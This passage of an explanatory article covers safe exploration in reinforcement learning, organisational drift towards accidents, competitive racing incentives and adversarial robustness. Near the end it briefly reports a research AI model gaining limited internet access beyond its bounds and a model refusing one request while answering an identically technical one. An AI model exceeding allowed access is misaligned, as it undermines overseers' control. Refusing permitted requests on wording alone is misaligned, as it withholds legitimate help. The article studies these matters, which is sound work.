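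They tested this rule on 100 random functions with 10,000 data sets each. On average, the interval failed to contain the whole function in 27% of the data sets. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function. Although they had given the algorithm a valid value for L, 2,862 of the runs tried an unsafe setting.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant whose safety depends on L rather than on the function's norm. L has a clearer physical meaning, but the agent cannot safely learn it from scratch, because every measurement used to estimate it would already have to be safe. Some knowledge must therefore come from outside the learning process.

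### Reaching separate safe regions

SafeOpt can expand only the safe region in which it starts. Suppose settings from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 are safe, while those in between are not. If performance equals the value of the setting, the best safe setting is 3, but SafeOpt never gets past 1 if it starts in the lower region.

*GoSafe*, by Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), can cross such gaps because it watches the machine during each trial and can interrupt it. Like the Simplex architecture, it switches to a backup policy before the machine fails, but it learns its backups from experience. It works in three stages:

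1. Explore settings from the machine's usual starting state, as SafeOpt does.
2. Explore other starting states, to learn from which states each safe policy can take over.
3. Try settings anywhere in the range, and switch to a backup if the machine reaches the boundary of the states from which one is known to work.

The third stage comes last because the agent knows few recoverable states at first and would have to interrupt many trials if it ran this stage earlier. If the agent discovers a new safe region, it explores that region with the first two stages. Under assumptions about the machine's dynamics, Baumann and colleagues prove that the method finds the best safe policy overall while avoiding failure with high probability. They also tested it on a real Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by turning a horizontal arm.

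The method depends on having time to intervene. If a bad setting caused failure immediately, a backup could not help and the agent would have to stay in its original region.

### Regret and violations

Reinforcement learning researchers usually measure the loss from learning by *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. With safety constraints, the comparison is with the best policy that satisfies them. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, in which case the average loss per episode tends to zero. When regret grows as √K, as in the noisy example, 100 times as many episodes lead to ten times the regret, so the average loss falls to a tenth.

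Most of this theory uses a *constrained Markov decision process*. Each action earns a reward and incurs a safety cost, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget. Researchers count violations in three ways. The table applies all three to four episodes, each with a budget of 10, where the agent's policies have expected costs of 12, 8, 12 and 8.

| Measure | Rule | Result |
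|---|---|---|
| Cumulative violation | Cheap episodes offset expensive ones | 0 |
| Hard violation | Only costs above the budget count | 4 |
| Zero violation | Every episode must stay within the budget | Not satisfied |

Cumulative violation is a poor measure of safety. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, point out that avoiding a collision does not "repair" an earlier crash.

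Even zero violation is weaker than a hard constraint in the sense used so far, because it limits only the expected cost of each episode.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can combine zero constraint violation with regret that grows roughly as √K. Its algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs to start with a *strictly safe* policy, one whose expected cost is below the budget. The difference between the budget and that expected cost is the policy's *slack*.

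The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. For rarely tried actions, it raises its estimate of the reward, which encourages exploration. It also raises its estimate of the cost, which rules out policies that might exceed the budget. Both adjustments shrink as data accumulate. In each episode, the agent uses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

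Suppose the budget is 10 per trip and the agent knows a safe route with a cost of 4 and a reward of 5. It estimates that a new route costs 8 and earns 7, but each figure could be off by 3. The new route is attractive because it might earn 10, but it might also cost 11. The agent can therefore choose it at random on at most 6/7 of trips, because the average cost is then at most

(1/7) × 4 + (6/7) × 11 = 10.

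The learner can use the new route more often as it learns more about it. A trip on that route may have an expected cost of 11, but this still counts as zero violation because the expected cost is averaged over the random choice of route.

With less slack, the agent can explore less. If the safe route has a cost of 9.9 instead of 4, the agent can take the new route on only 9% of trips. OptPess-LP also has to start by repeating the safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the true cost and the budget. The agent needs to know the cost to within 3 units if it is 4, but to within 0.05 if it is 9.9, which takes about 3,600 times as much data.

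For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Liu and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as K grows, regret is at most of order

H³√(S³AK) / slack.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to

H^2.5 √(S²AK) / slack.

With 50 states and 100 steps, the newer bound is about 70 times smaller, ignoring constants. Most of the improvement over earlier methods comes from being less pessimistic about errors in predicting the next state. Earlier methods assumed that at every step, such an error could have the largest possible effect on the cost of the rest of the episode. Yu and colleagues use the fact that the sum of the variances of these effects is bounded, so they cannot all be that large.

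If the slack is proportional to H, the new bound is a factor of √S above the lowest regret possible without constraints. So a safety requirement with plenty of slack need not make learning much slower.

An agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists, but not which one it is, can't guarantee zero violation. In that case, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps cumulative violation below a limit that doesn't grow with K. Stradi and colleagues achieve the same for hard violation by first finding a strictly safe policy and then exploring with it. Starting with a known safe policy therefore lets the agent avoid a finite amount of violation early in training.

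### Why slack matters

Stradi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can remove the dependence on slack. Let ρ be the slack of the safest policy available. They construct two decision problems with a single state and one constraint. Any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √T over T episodes in the first problem must have regret of at least order

√T/ρ

in the second, with a probability of nearly 3/4.

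The two routes help explain why. Suppose the new route earns 1 more than the safe one and its average cost is either 10 or 10.01, with a standard deviation of 1 per trip. Even after 10,000 trips, the agent can hardly tell which average is right. To stay within the budget in both cases, it must sometimes take the safe route. If the safe route costs 4, the agent must take it on 0.17% of trips, which loses 17 units of reward over 10,000 trips. If the safe route costs 9.9, the agent must take it on 9.1% of trips and loses 909 units. This loss is unnecessary if the new route's average cost is 10, but the agent cannot know that it is.

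This lower bound applies even if rewards are drawn from a fixed distribution. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm also handles rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. But when the slack is below 1, its regret bound grows as one over the square of the slack, which leaves a gap between it and the lower bound.

These guarantees also don't extend to a strict ban on failure, because they depend on slack. Suppose an episode counts as 1 against the budget if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. Ruling out failure then means setting the budget to zero, which leaves even a perfectly safe policy with no slack, and the regret bounds become infinite. SafeOpt avoids this problem because it measures the distance to failure, so the agent can detect that it is getting close before it fails.

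### Strict and loose thresholds

Sometimes the agent doesn't know the safety requirement. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the example of a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. Their algorithm, SPOT, estimates the safety threshold from experience. Its strict version uses the most demanding threshold consistent with the data, and its loose version uses the least demanding one. If the estimated speed limit is 50 ± 10 km/h, the strict version lets the car drive at up to 40 km/h and the loose version at up to 60 km/h.

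Zuo and He conclude that strict thresholds lead to fewer violations but more regret than loose ones. They suggest blending the two to set the balance between safety and performance.

Their evidence for this trade-off is a comparison of upper bounds, which limit how badly each version can do but don't show its typical performance. In both versions, regret and violation grow roughly as √T, so even strict thresholds don't guarantee zero violation. Violation is also summed over episodes, so a careful episode can offset a dangerous one.

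The difference between the versions shrinks as the agent learns. With 100 times as much data, the uncertainty about the speed limit falls from 10 to 1 km/h, and the two versions allow 49 and 51 km/h.

### Testing a policy in many possible worlds

The algorithms with regret bounds count visits to a finite number of states, which is impossible for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. In May 2026, Vignola and colleagues introduced SBSRL, a method for such systems. Before each episode, the agent simulates possible policies in many randomly drawn models of the system, all consistent with the data so far. It considers only policies whose expected cost stays below the budget by a set margin in every model.

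Among these policies, the agent picks the one with the highest predicted reward that also passes through sufficiently uncertain situations. If the most rewarding policy is already informative enough, the agent gives up no reward by exploring. Once none of the safe policies is informative enough, the agent stops exploring and uses the best one it has found.

The proof rests on the following assumptions:

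- The random disturbances are Gaussian.
- The agent starts with a model whose error has a known bound B, again measured by a norm.
- At least one policy is safe, with some slack, in every world that this bound allows.
- The system is regular enough for a finite amount of data to describe it well.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy meets the budget and exploration ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is within ε of the best one that the agent can reach through a continuous series of policies with a certain amount of slack. As with SafeOpt, there may be better policies that no such series reaches.

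The guarantee requires many models because at least one of them must closely match reality. For a system with four state variables, B = 3 and a 1% chance that no model matches closely enough, Vignola and colleagues' formula requires more than 300 million. They describe the formula as a worst case and report that far fewer models were enough in practice.

The simulated tasks were to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a moving cart. Over five runs of each task, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. An agent that checked its policy only in the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of an earlier method that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

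The team then tested the method on a remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. They trained the agent on recorded drives, then let it learn on the real car, making 60 decisions a second. The agent improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget in all three runs, though three such runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63% per run. The car used neural networks instead of the Gaussian processes in the proof, so the guarantee did not cover it. The budget limited only the expected energy lost in collisions, so a collision would not necessarily have counted as a violation.

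### Which losses are temporary?

The loss from learning is temporary if more measurements can remove it. In the noisy example, the average loss per run falls towards zero as long as the agent keeps learning. If the agent stops learning once it knows safety to within ε, it must stay ε away from the edge from then on.

That distance can keep the agent from reaching much better settings. Suppose safety falls to 0.03 at a = 0.6 and then rises again, so that every setting up to a = 3 is safe. An agent that knows safety only to within 0.05 cannot pass the dip and never learns what lies beyond it. If it knows safety to within 0.02, it can get through in small steps, but with the measurement noise from before, this requires 100 measurements per setting instead of 16. The agent can therefore avoid permanently missing the better settings by taking longer to learn. If safety falls below zero at the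 dip, however, no number of measurements will get it across without a backup.

Early failures can also make an agent permanently too cautious. Mani and colleagues trained agents to cross a simulated island, where entering the water ended the episode with a penalty. A standard learning agent came to rate nearly every position as dangerous. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point and did not reliably reach the goal. When the researchers also gave it the distance to the nearest water, it learned to cross the island.

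One method trains a second network to predict how soon the agent might reach an unsafe state. It improved performance and reduced failures on several tasks, but the agents still failed during training because they started with no knowledge of the danger.

Part of the loss is permanent if the edge moves. If worn tyres can shift the edge by up to 0.01 a day and the agent measures it once a week, the agent has to stay up to 0.07 further from its last estimate, however well it has learned. Measuring more often reduces this distance, but the agent has to keep measuring for as long as the edge can move.

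## Does competition push systems over the edge?

Tyre wear can move the edge of the safe set over days, but a competitor can move it in a fraction of a second. A line through a corner may be safe on an empty track but cause a collision if another car takes it too. Competition can also reward going close to the edge. The pilots who tested the safety filter on the X-62 gained nothing by crossing a limit, but a racing driver who takes a risk may win, and a company that does so may make more money.

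### Racing drones in traffic

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) studied competition between small four-rotor drones that fly at up to 22 m/s (79 km/h). They trained the policies in simulation, then ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races, mixing policies trained in different ways.

The simplest kind of training taught a policy to fly the course alone as fast as possible, without observing other drones. The most elaborate kind, league play, trained a policy against earlier versions of itself three quarters of the time and against opponents from a pool of 20 fixed policies the rest of the time. Four of those 20 had trained alone and made no attempt to avoid other drones.

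| Training | Average lap | Result in mixed races |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | Crashed in most races |
| Together with three other learners | 5.02 s | Crashed less, but coped badly with unfamiliar opponents |
| Against earlier versions of itself | 5.06 s | Completed about 80% of the race on average |
| League play | 4.96 s | Completed the most |

The table only partly supports the clear trade-off that Geles and colleagues see between speed and safety. League play produced both faster laps and fewer crashes than two of the other methods. Only the policies that had trained alone were faster, by 0.03 seconds a lap, or 0.6%. A trade-off does appear within league play, where the reward included a penalty for flying close to an opponent. A larger penalty made the drones safer but slower.

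A policy's safety also depended on its opponents. Policies trained together avoided one another by learning to fly different lines, but this stopped working against other opponents. When each of them raced against copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60%. Copies of a policy trained alone all flew the same line, and in four-drone races they collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

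League play coped better, but it had limits too. Its policies had trained in races of four, and in such races against copies of themselves, each drone flew on average about 90% of the three laps before finishing or crashing. With eight drones on the course, that average fell to 56%.

Geles and colleagues then raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who steered his own drone by remote control.

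| Race | Completion, league-play drones | Completion, champion |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against the champion (5 races) | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against the champion (4 races) | 92% | 58% |

The champion was usually behind and tried increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. He said that falling behind at the start forces a pilot to take riskier lines. The learned policies kept similar distances whether they were leading or trailing.

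This is evidence that competition can push a skilled person past the safe limit, but it comes from one pilot and nine races. The drones also received the position and speed of every competitor from a system of 42 cameras, while the champion saw only the view from his own drone. Some of his crashes may have come from his limited view rather than from the risks he chose to take.

### When only the winner counts

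In the simulated races, the policies trained alone won most often, even though they also crashed most often. Geles and colleagues point out that such a policy may be better if only first place matters, but that any scoring that rewards consistent finishes favours league play.

Suppose a bold drone finishes 45% of its races and wins 80% of those, while a careful one finishes 90% and wins 30% of those. The bold drone then wins 36% of all its races and the careful one 27%. The table compares their average scores under three sets of rules.

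| Scoring rule | Bold drone | Careful drone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for a win | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 points for a win, 6 for any other finish | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| 10 points for a win, minus 5 for a crash | 0.9 | 2.2 |

When only the winner gets a prize, the bold drone does better unless its owner loses more than 2 points (a fifth of the prize) when it crashes. As with the finite penalties for failure discussed earlier, the best policy depends on the size of the loss.

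The choice also depends on who bears the damage. If a collision destroys two drones worth 1.5 points each, the owner of the bold drone loses only 1.5 points and still does better by being bold. If one owner bore the full 3-point loss, the careful drone would be the better choice. Competitors can therefore take more risk than is good for them as a group, even if each calculates correctly.

A bold drone's advantage also depends on rivals giving way. If every owner enters a bold drone, the drones can collide, as the four copies did at the first gate. Race organisers can reduce the incentive to enter bold drones without modifying the drones, for example by awarding points for lower places or charging for damage.

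### How organisations drift towards accidents

An organisation under commercial pressure can approach the edge without anyone choosing a bold strategy. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures an organisation's way of working as a point that moves within three boundaries. Crossing one bankrupts the organisation, crossing another gives staff more work than they can accept, and crossing the third can cause an accident.

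Managers cut costs, which moves the point away from bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures tend to move it towards the accident boundary. People constantly vary their methods as conditions change, and they tend to keep the variations that save money or effort. The organisation can therefore drift a long way through small steps that each seem reasonable.

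Rasmussen's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Time pressure and a transfer to a port with a different berth had changed how the crew docked. These decisions came from different departments and companies, and nobody making them could easily see how they would combine.

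Layers of protection can hide the drift. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 emergencies. All three then fail together once in a million emergencies. If cost cutting raises each failure rate to one in ten, they fail together once in 1,000 emergencies, or 1,000 times as often. The staff may notice nothing for years, because one working safeguard is enough to prevent an accident. In practice the risk may be even higher, since the same budget cut can weaken all three at once.

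Rasmussen concludes from court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl that these accidents came from a systematic drift under cost pressure, not from independent errors that happened to coincide. The reports support this explanation but can't show how often such drift leads to disaster, because they cover only organisations that had accidents. Many others under similar pressure may have had none.

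Rasmussen expects people to adapt to a wider safety margin and use it up. Safety campaigns can counteract this, but only while they last. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. He argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure.

*Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?* (Rasmussen and Batstone, 1989) reports a comparison that Peter Benton, then head of the British Institute of Management, made at a World Bank workshop. A good sailor with a detailed chart can pass close to the reefs and win the race, while a sailor without one must either stay far away or risk the ship.

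Written limits often differ from the actual limits of safe operation. Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022) gives the example of an aircraft leaving a runway under a rule that allows 30 knots. On ice, the pilots may lose directional control at 20 knots, so obeying the rule does not keep them safe. On a dry surface with a gentle exit, they may keep control up to 45 knots, so the rule slows them unnecessarily.

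### Flirting with the margin

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied this model to hospitals. They added a *marginal boundary*, the limit an organisation treats as acceptable, which lies some way inside the accident boundary. Staff who notice they have crossed the marginal boundary usually hurry back and call the episode a near miss.

Nobody knows exactly where the accident boundary lies, because only accidents reveal its position clearly. If an organisation crosses its marginal boundary and nothing bad happens, it may come to regard the new position as normal. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin". During a long period without accidents, the marginal boundary creeps outwards until a painful and well-publicised accident moves it back.

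Treating a hundred accident-free crossings as proof of safety is partly a statistical mistake, because that record is still compatible with an accident rate of up to 3% per crossing. At that rate, a manager who makes the practice routine can expect an accident within the next few hundred crossings.

In this model, risk depends on how far an organisation is from the boundary and how much its position fluctuates. Cook and Rasmussen say some organisations work near the margin for long periods and stay safe by keeping their movements small. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve and the boundary is three standard deviations from the average position, doubling the size of the fluctuations raises the share of time spent over the boundary from 0.135% to 6.7%, even though the average position has not changed.

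Efficiency can cause such a jump. Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital in which a patient could not leave the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. One of the patients in the recovery room was waiting for a bed in intensive care. The patient in that bed was ready for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed held a man who was waiting for a relative to drive him home, so a delay in his ride could hold up surgery.

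They call this condition "going solid", a term for a nuclear plant's boiler that has filled completely with water and become hard to control. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Full beds can improve a hospital's finances by spreading its fixed costs over more patients. But the empty beds had been absorbing small disturbances, and without them a delay in one unit quickly affected the others.

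Staff can work against this. In *Going solid & flirting with the margin*, Cook (2015) told air traffic control managers that it is surprising how few accidents happen. He credits operators who loosen the connections between parts of the system as it nears the margin, or deliberately give up some goals. For instance, controllers can divide a busy sector of airspace between them. This takes spare people, and a company under pressure to cut costs may already have let them go.

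According to *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (2026), hospital staff under temporary pressure may return to good practice once it eases, but sustained pressure can turn their workarounds into habits.

### When drivers spend protection on speed

Better equipment moves the edge outwards, but people may respond by moving closer to it. Suppose new tyres raise the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.9 for the car that is 50 m from a wall. A driver who keeps to the old limit of 28.0 m/s can now stop with 5.6 m to spare, but one who speeds up to the new limit of 29.7 m/s has no more room than before and will hit the wall faster if something goes wrong. Psychologists call this response *risk compensation*.

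Rasmussen cites work by Aschenbrenner and colleagues on anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard. In the 1980s, the researchers followed a Munich taxi fleet in which only some cars had the brakes. The psychologist Gerald Wilde recounts the results in *Target Risk*. Among 747 accidents, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Observers who rode along without revealing their purpose found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply. These drivers also went faster at one of the four points where the researchers measured speed.

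The drivers thus appear to have used the extra protection to drive faster and more roughly. Taxi drivers earn more by finishing trips sooner, so the result may not carry over to private motorists. It also doesn't show that people always compensate fully for added protection.

Wilde explained such findings by proposing that people aim for a constant level of perceived risk. Rasmussen doubts that drivers track anything as abstract as risk and thinks they respond to how the car handles near the point where they would lose control. If he is right, drivers would compensate less for a protection they can't feel, such as a stronger passenger cabin, than for better brakes.

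He adds that compensation can leave people worse off. If a redesign moves the boundary outwards but makes the loss of control more abrupt, drivers who approach the new boundary have less chance to recover from a mistake. A tyre that has more grip but loses it suddenly could have this effect.

### The case of the aircraft carriers

Some organisations seem to resist the drift. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets take off and land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons. They placed carrier flight operations closest to the "edge of the envelope" of all the activities their group studied. The crews were young and turned over almost completely within about 40 months, yet the ships performed very well.

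Rochlin and colleagues write that the crews treated safety and reliability as fixed conditions and worked on efficiency within them. Control engineers follow the same order when they compute a safe set and then optimise inside it.

Several habits supported this. Even the most junior sailor on deck who saw a danger had a duty to stop flight operations without asking a superior. Nobody punished sailors who were wrong, and those who were right often received public praise. Because new people constantly arrived, officers and crew also had to keep explaining and questioning their procedures.

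Another explanation, from Rasmussen and Batstone, is that an aircraft carrier's crew meets the limit of control every day and learns what it feels like. In a chemical or nuclear plant with many layers of protection, the staff almost never see the conditions that lead to a major accident, so they have little chance to develop the same intuition.

Even so, cost pressure affected the carriers. The Navy shortened one ship's training period by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. They succeeded, but Rochlin and colleagues observed higher risks to people and equipment.

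#### The normal-accident reply

The carrier study was partly an answer to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed *normal accident theory* after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or quickly understands, with tight coupling, where a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it.

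Adding safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that aircraft carriers do not refute Perrow because they lack both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Their crews understood the technology almost completely, and in peacetime they could delay or divert aircraft if conditions became dangerous. Air traffic control, another common example of high reliability, is safe largely because its designers divided the airspace into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart.

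The researchers also watched the carriers in peacetime, when the main goal was to launch and land aircraft safely, so few other goals competed with safety. In war, commanders may need to launch aircraft faster and accept more danger. Dulac and colleagues could find no statistics comparing accident rates in peacetime and war.

They also question the safety record of organisations described as highly reliable. One definition counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. If every second counts as an opportunity to fail, there are 86,400 opportunities in a day, so an organisation with a fatal accident every day could qualify. Carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate when measured against the amount of activity.

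*Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the high-reliability school, concedes that the original studies covered units within larger organisations and did not necessarily represent those organisations as a whole. Flight operations are only part of a carrier's work, and people outside the flight deck made the budget decisions that shortened the training.

Dulac and colleagues contrast the carriers with NASA's Space Shuttle, where technical uncertainty and schedule pressure occurred together. More than 4,000 of the Shuttle's components could destroy the vehicle if they failed, or had only a redundant function as backup, and at any time over 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the International Space Station, while managers maintained that safety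 came first.

But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) add that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A team can do its job reliably and still cause an accident if the job itself is unsafe, as when everyone at a company meets a deadline that leaves no time for inspections.

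The two sides therefore disagree more about how many organisations meet the conditions for working safely near the edge than about what those conditions are. The carriers had spare capacity, a well-understood task and people who could stop work without penalty. Competition threatens the first of these most directly, because spare capacity looks like waste until something goes wrong.

### Robotaxis that drive more boldly

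Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, faces this pressure on public roads. A robotaxi that always gives way is slow and can hold up other traffic. In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo had deliberately made its cars drive more assertively.

Waymo's crash record is still far better than that of human drivers. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles (435 million km) up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as *Fortune* reported that November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

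This comparison shows that a commercial system can be both useful and much safer than the people it replaces. It doesn't show whether bolder driving made the cars less safe, which would require comparing crash rates on similar roads before and after the change. If the cars' crash rate had risen from 10% to 18% of the human rate, they would still crash 82% less often than human drivers.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, but it stopped driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars continued to operate on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to *Waymo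 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

These events don't show that assertive driving caused the failures. On a closed road, the usual rules no longer describe where a car may safely go, and even a cautious car can misread the situation. Such situations are hard to avoid at scale. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so an error that occurs once in a million rides happens about every two weeks.

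The regulator's ban also gave Waymo a financial incentive to prevent errors, even those that hurt nobody. The company lost its freeway business for a time but kept the part of its service where the problem had not arisen.

### Races to build AI

A company that loses a week of taxi rides can recover, but some competitors believe that the first to finish will win nearly everything. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled such a contest between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

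x − s

finishes first, so every unit of safety costs a unit of speed. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the other team must accept a safety level just below s − Δ. This is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore prevent an overtaking attempt only by keeping its safety at or below

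s = Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.4, that level rises to 0.5. If the enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe, because the other team would rather lose than risk overtaking.

Information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one third, so the average risk is 67%. Teams that know the race is close give up almost all their safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert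 Trager, examines the role of such knowledge in races between states.

Armstrong and colleagues assume the trade-off, since the formula x − s in their model makes safety slow a team down by definition. The drones trained by league play were only 0.6% slower and finished far more races. Safety could likewise help an AI team finish if an unsafe system caused failures that interrupted its own development. The model also has only one winner, and each team decides only once, so it can't respond when a rival slows down.

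In late 2026, two leading AI companies did slow down. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the pause and the company's new controls. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

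Both companies gave up time while their rivals could continue, so competition still left some room for caution. But the sacrifice may have been small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. If the estimate is right, the delay reduced Anthropic's lead only slightly, and its value for safety depends mainly on what the company's staff fix during those six weeks.

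## Does the same hold for classifiers, language models and AI agents?

The companies in this race build systems whose safe set nobody can compute. For the car approaching a wall, the formula 2μgd − v² shows how close the car is to the edge, and a model of the brakes predicts the effect of each action. For a language model, no agreed function measures how far an answer is from causing harm, and no reliable model predicts what people will do with the answer.

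*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety. It found no single set of safety tests that developers apply consistently to the most advanced models. Developers choose their own attacks, judges and number of attempts, so a model that scores 95% in one company's test isn't necessarily safer than one that scores 90% in another's.

The boundary also depends on context and intent, which a model has to guess from the text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests that the OpenAI researchers sent to o3, one of the company's earlier models. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. The model answered one in full and refused the other, whose wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

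The theorem about perfect filters therefore doesn't apply directly to language models, because it assumes a known safe set. But designers can still set a conservative or permissive boundary, and choose between penalising failures and ruling them out. Image classifiers are an intermediate case, since researchers can at least measure the distance between two images exactly.

### Accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

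An image classifier assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. Tiny changes to the pixels, often invisible to people, can make it choose a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers call such altered pictures *adversarial examples*. A classifier's *clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered pictures it labels correctly. Its *robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed, usually with a limit ε on the change to each pixel. The attacker corresponds to the worst-case disturbance in a Hamilton–Jacobi calculation.

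The most successful defence is adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging change to each training picture and trains the classifier on the altered picture. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that such a loss can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data.

In the paper's example, a classifier has to tell two classes apart. One strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, indicates the right class 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other. With 10,000 weak features that average 0.03 or −0.03, their mean identifies the class 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features look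 exactly like those of the other class, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. This shift is too small to disguise the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases, and a classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% can follow it in at most a fifth of them. The attack makes the other 95% of cases look the same as these, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak ones the other. The classifier then follows the strong feature just as rarely, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a clean accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to

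pδ/(1 − p).

#### Are real pictures far enough apart?

The conflict in this example arises because the attacker can erase most of the difference between the classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether an attacker can do the same to real pictures. They measured the distance from each picture to the nearest one with a different label, where distance means the largest difference at any pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

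CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Any two of its training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel. Attackers in standard tests may change each pixel by up to 0.031, so an altered training picture is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other. A classifier that picks the nearest class therefore always gets it right. Yang and colleagues proved more generally that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under all changes up to r. After setting aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures, they found that the smallest distance between classes was at least three times the usual limit on attacks in all four collections they examined.

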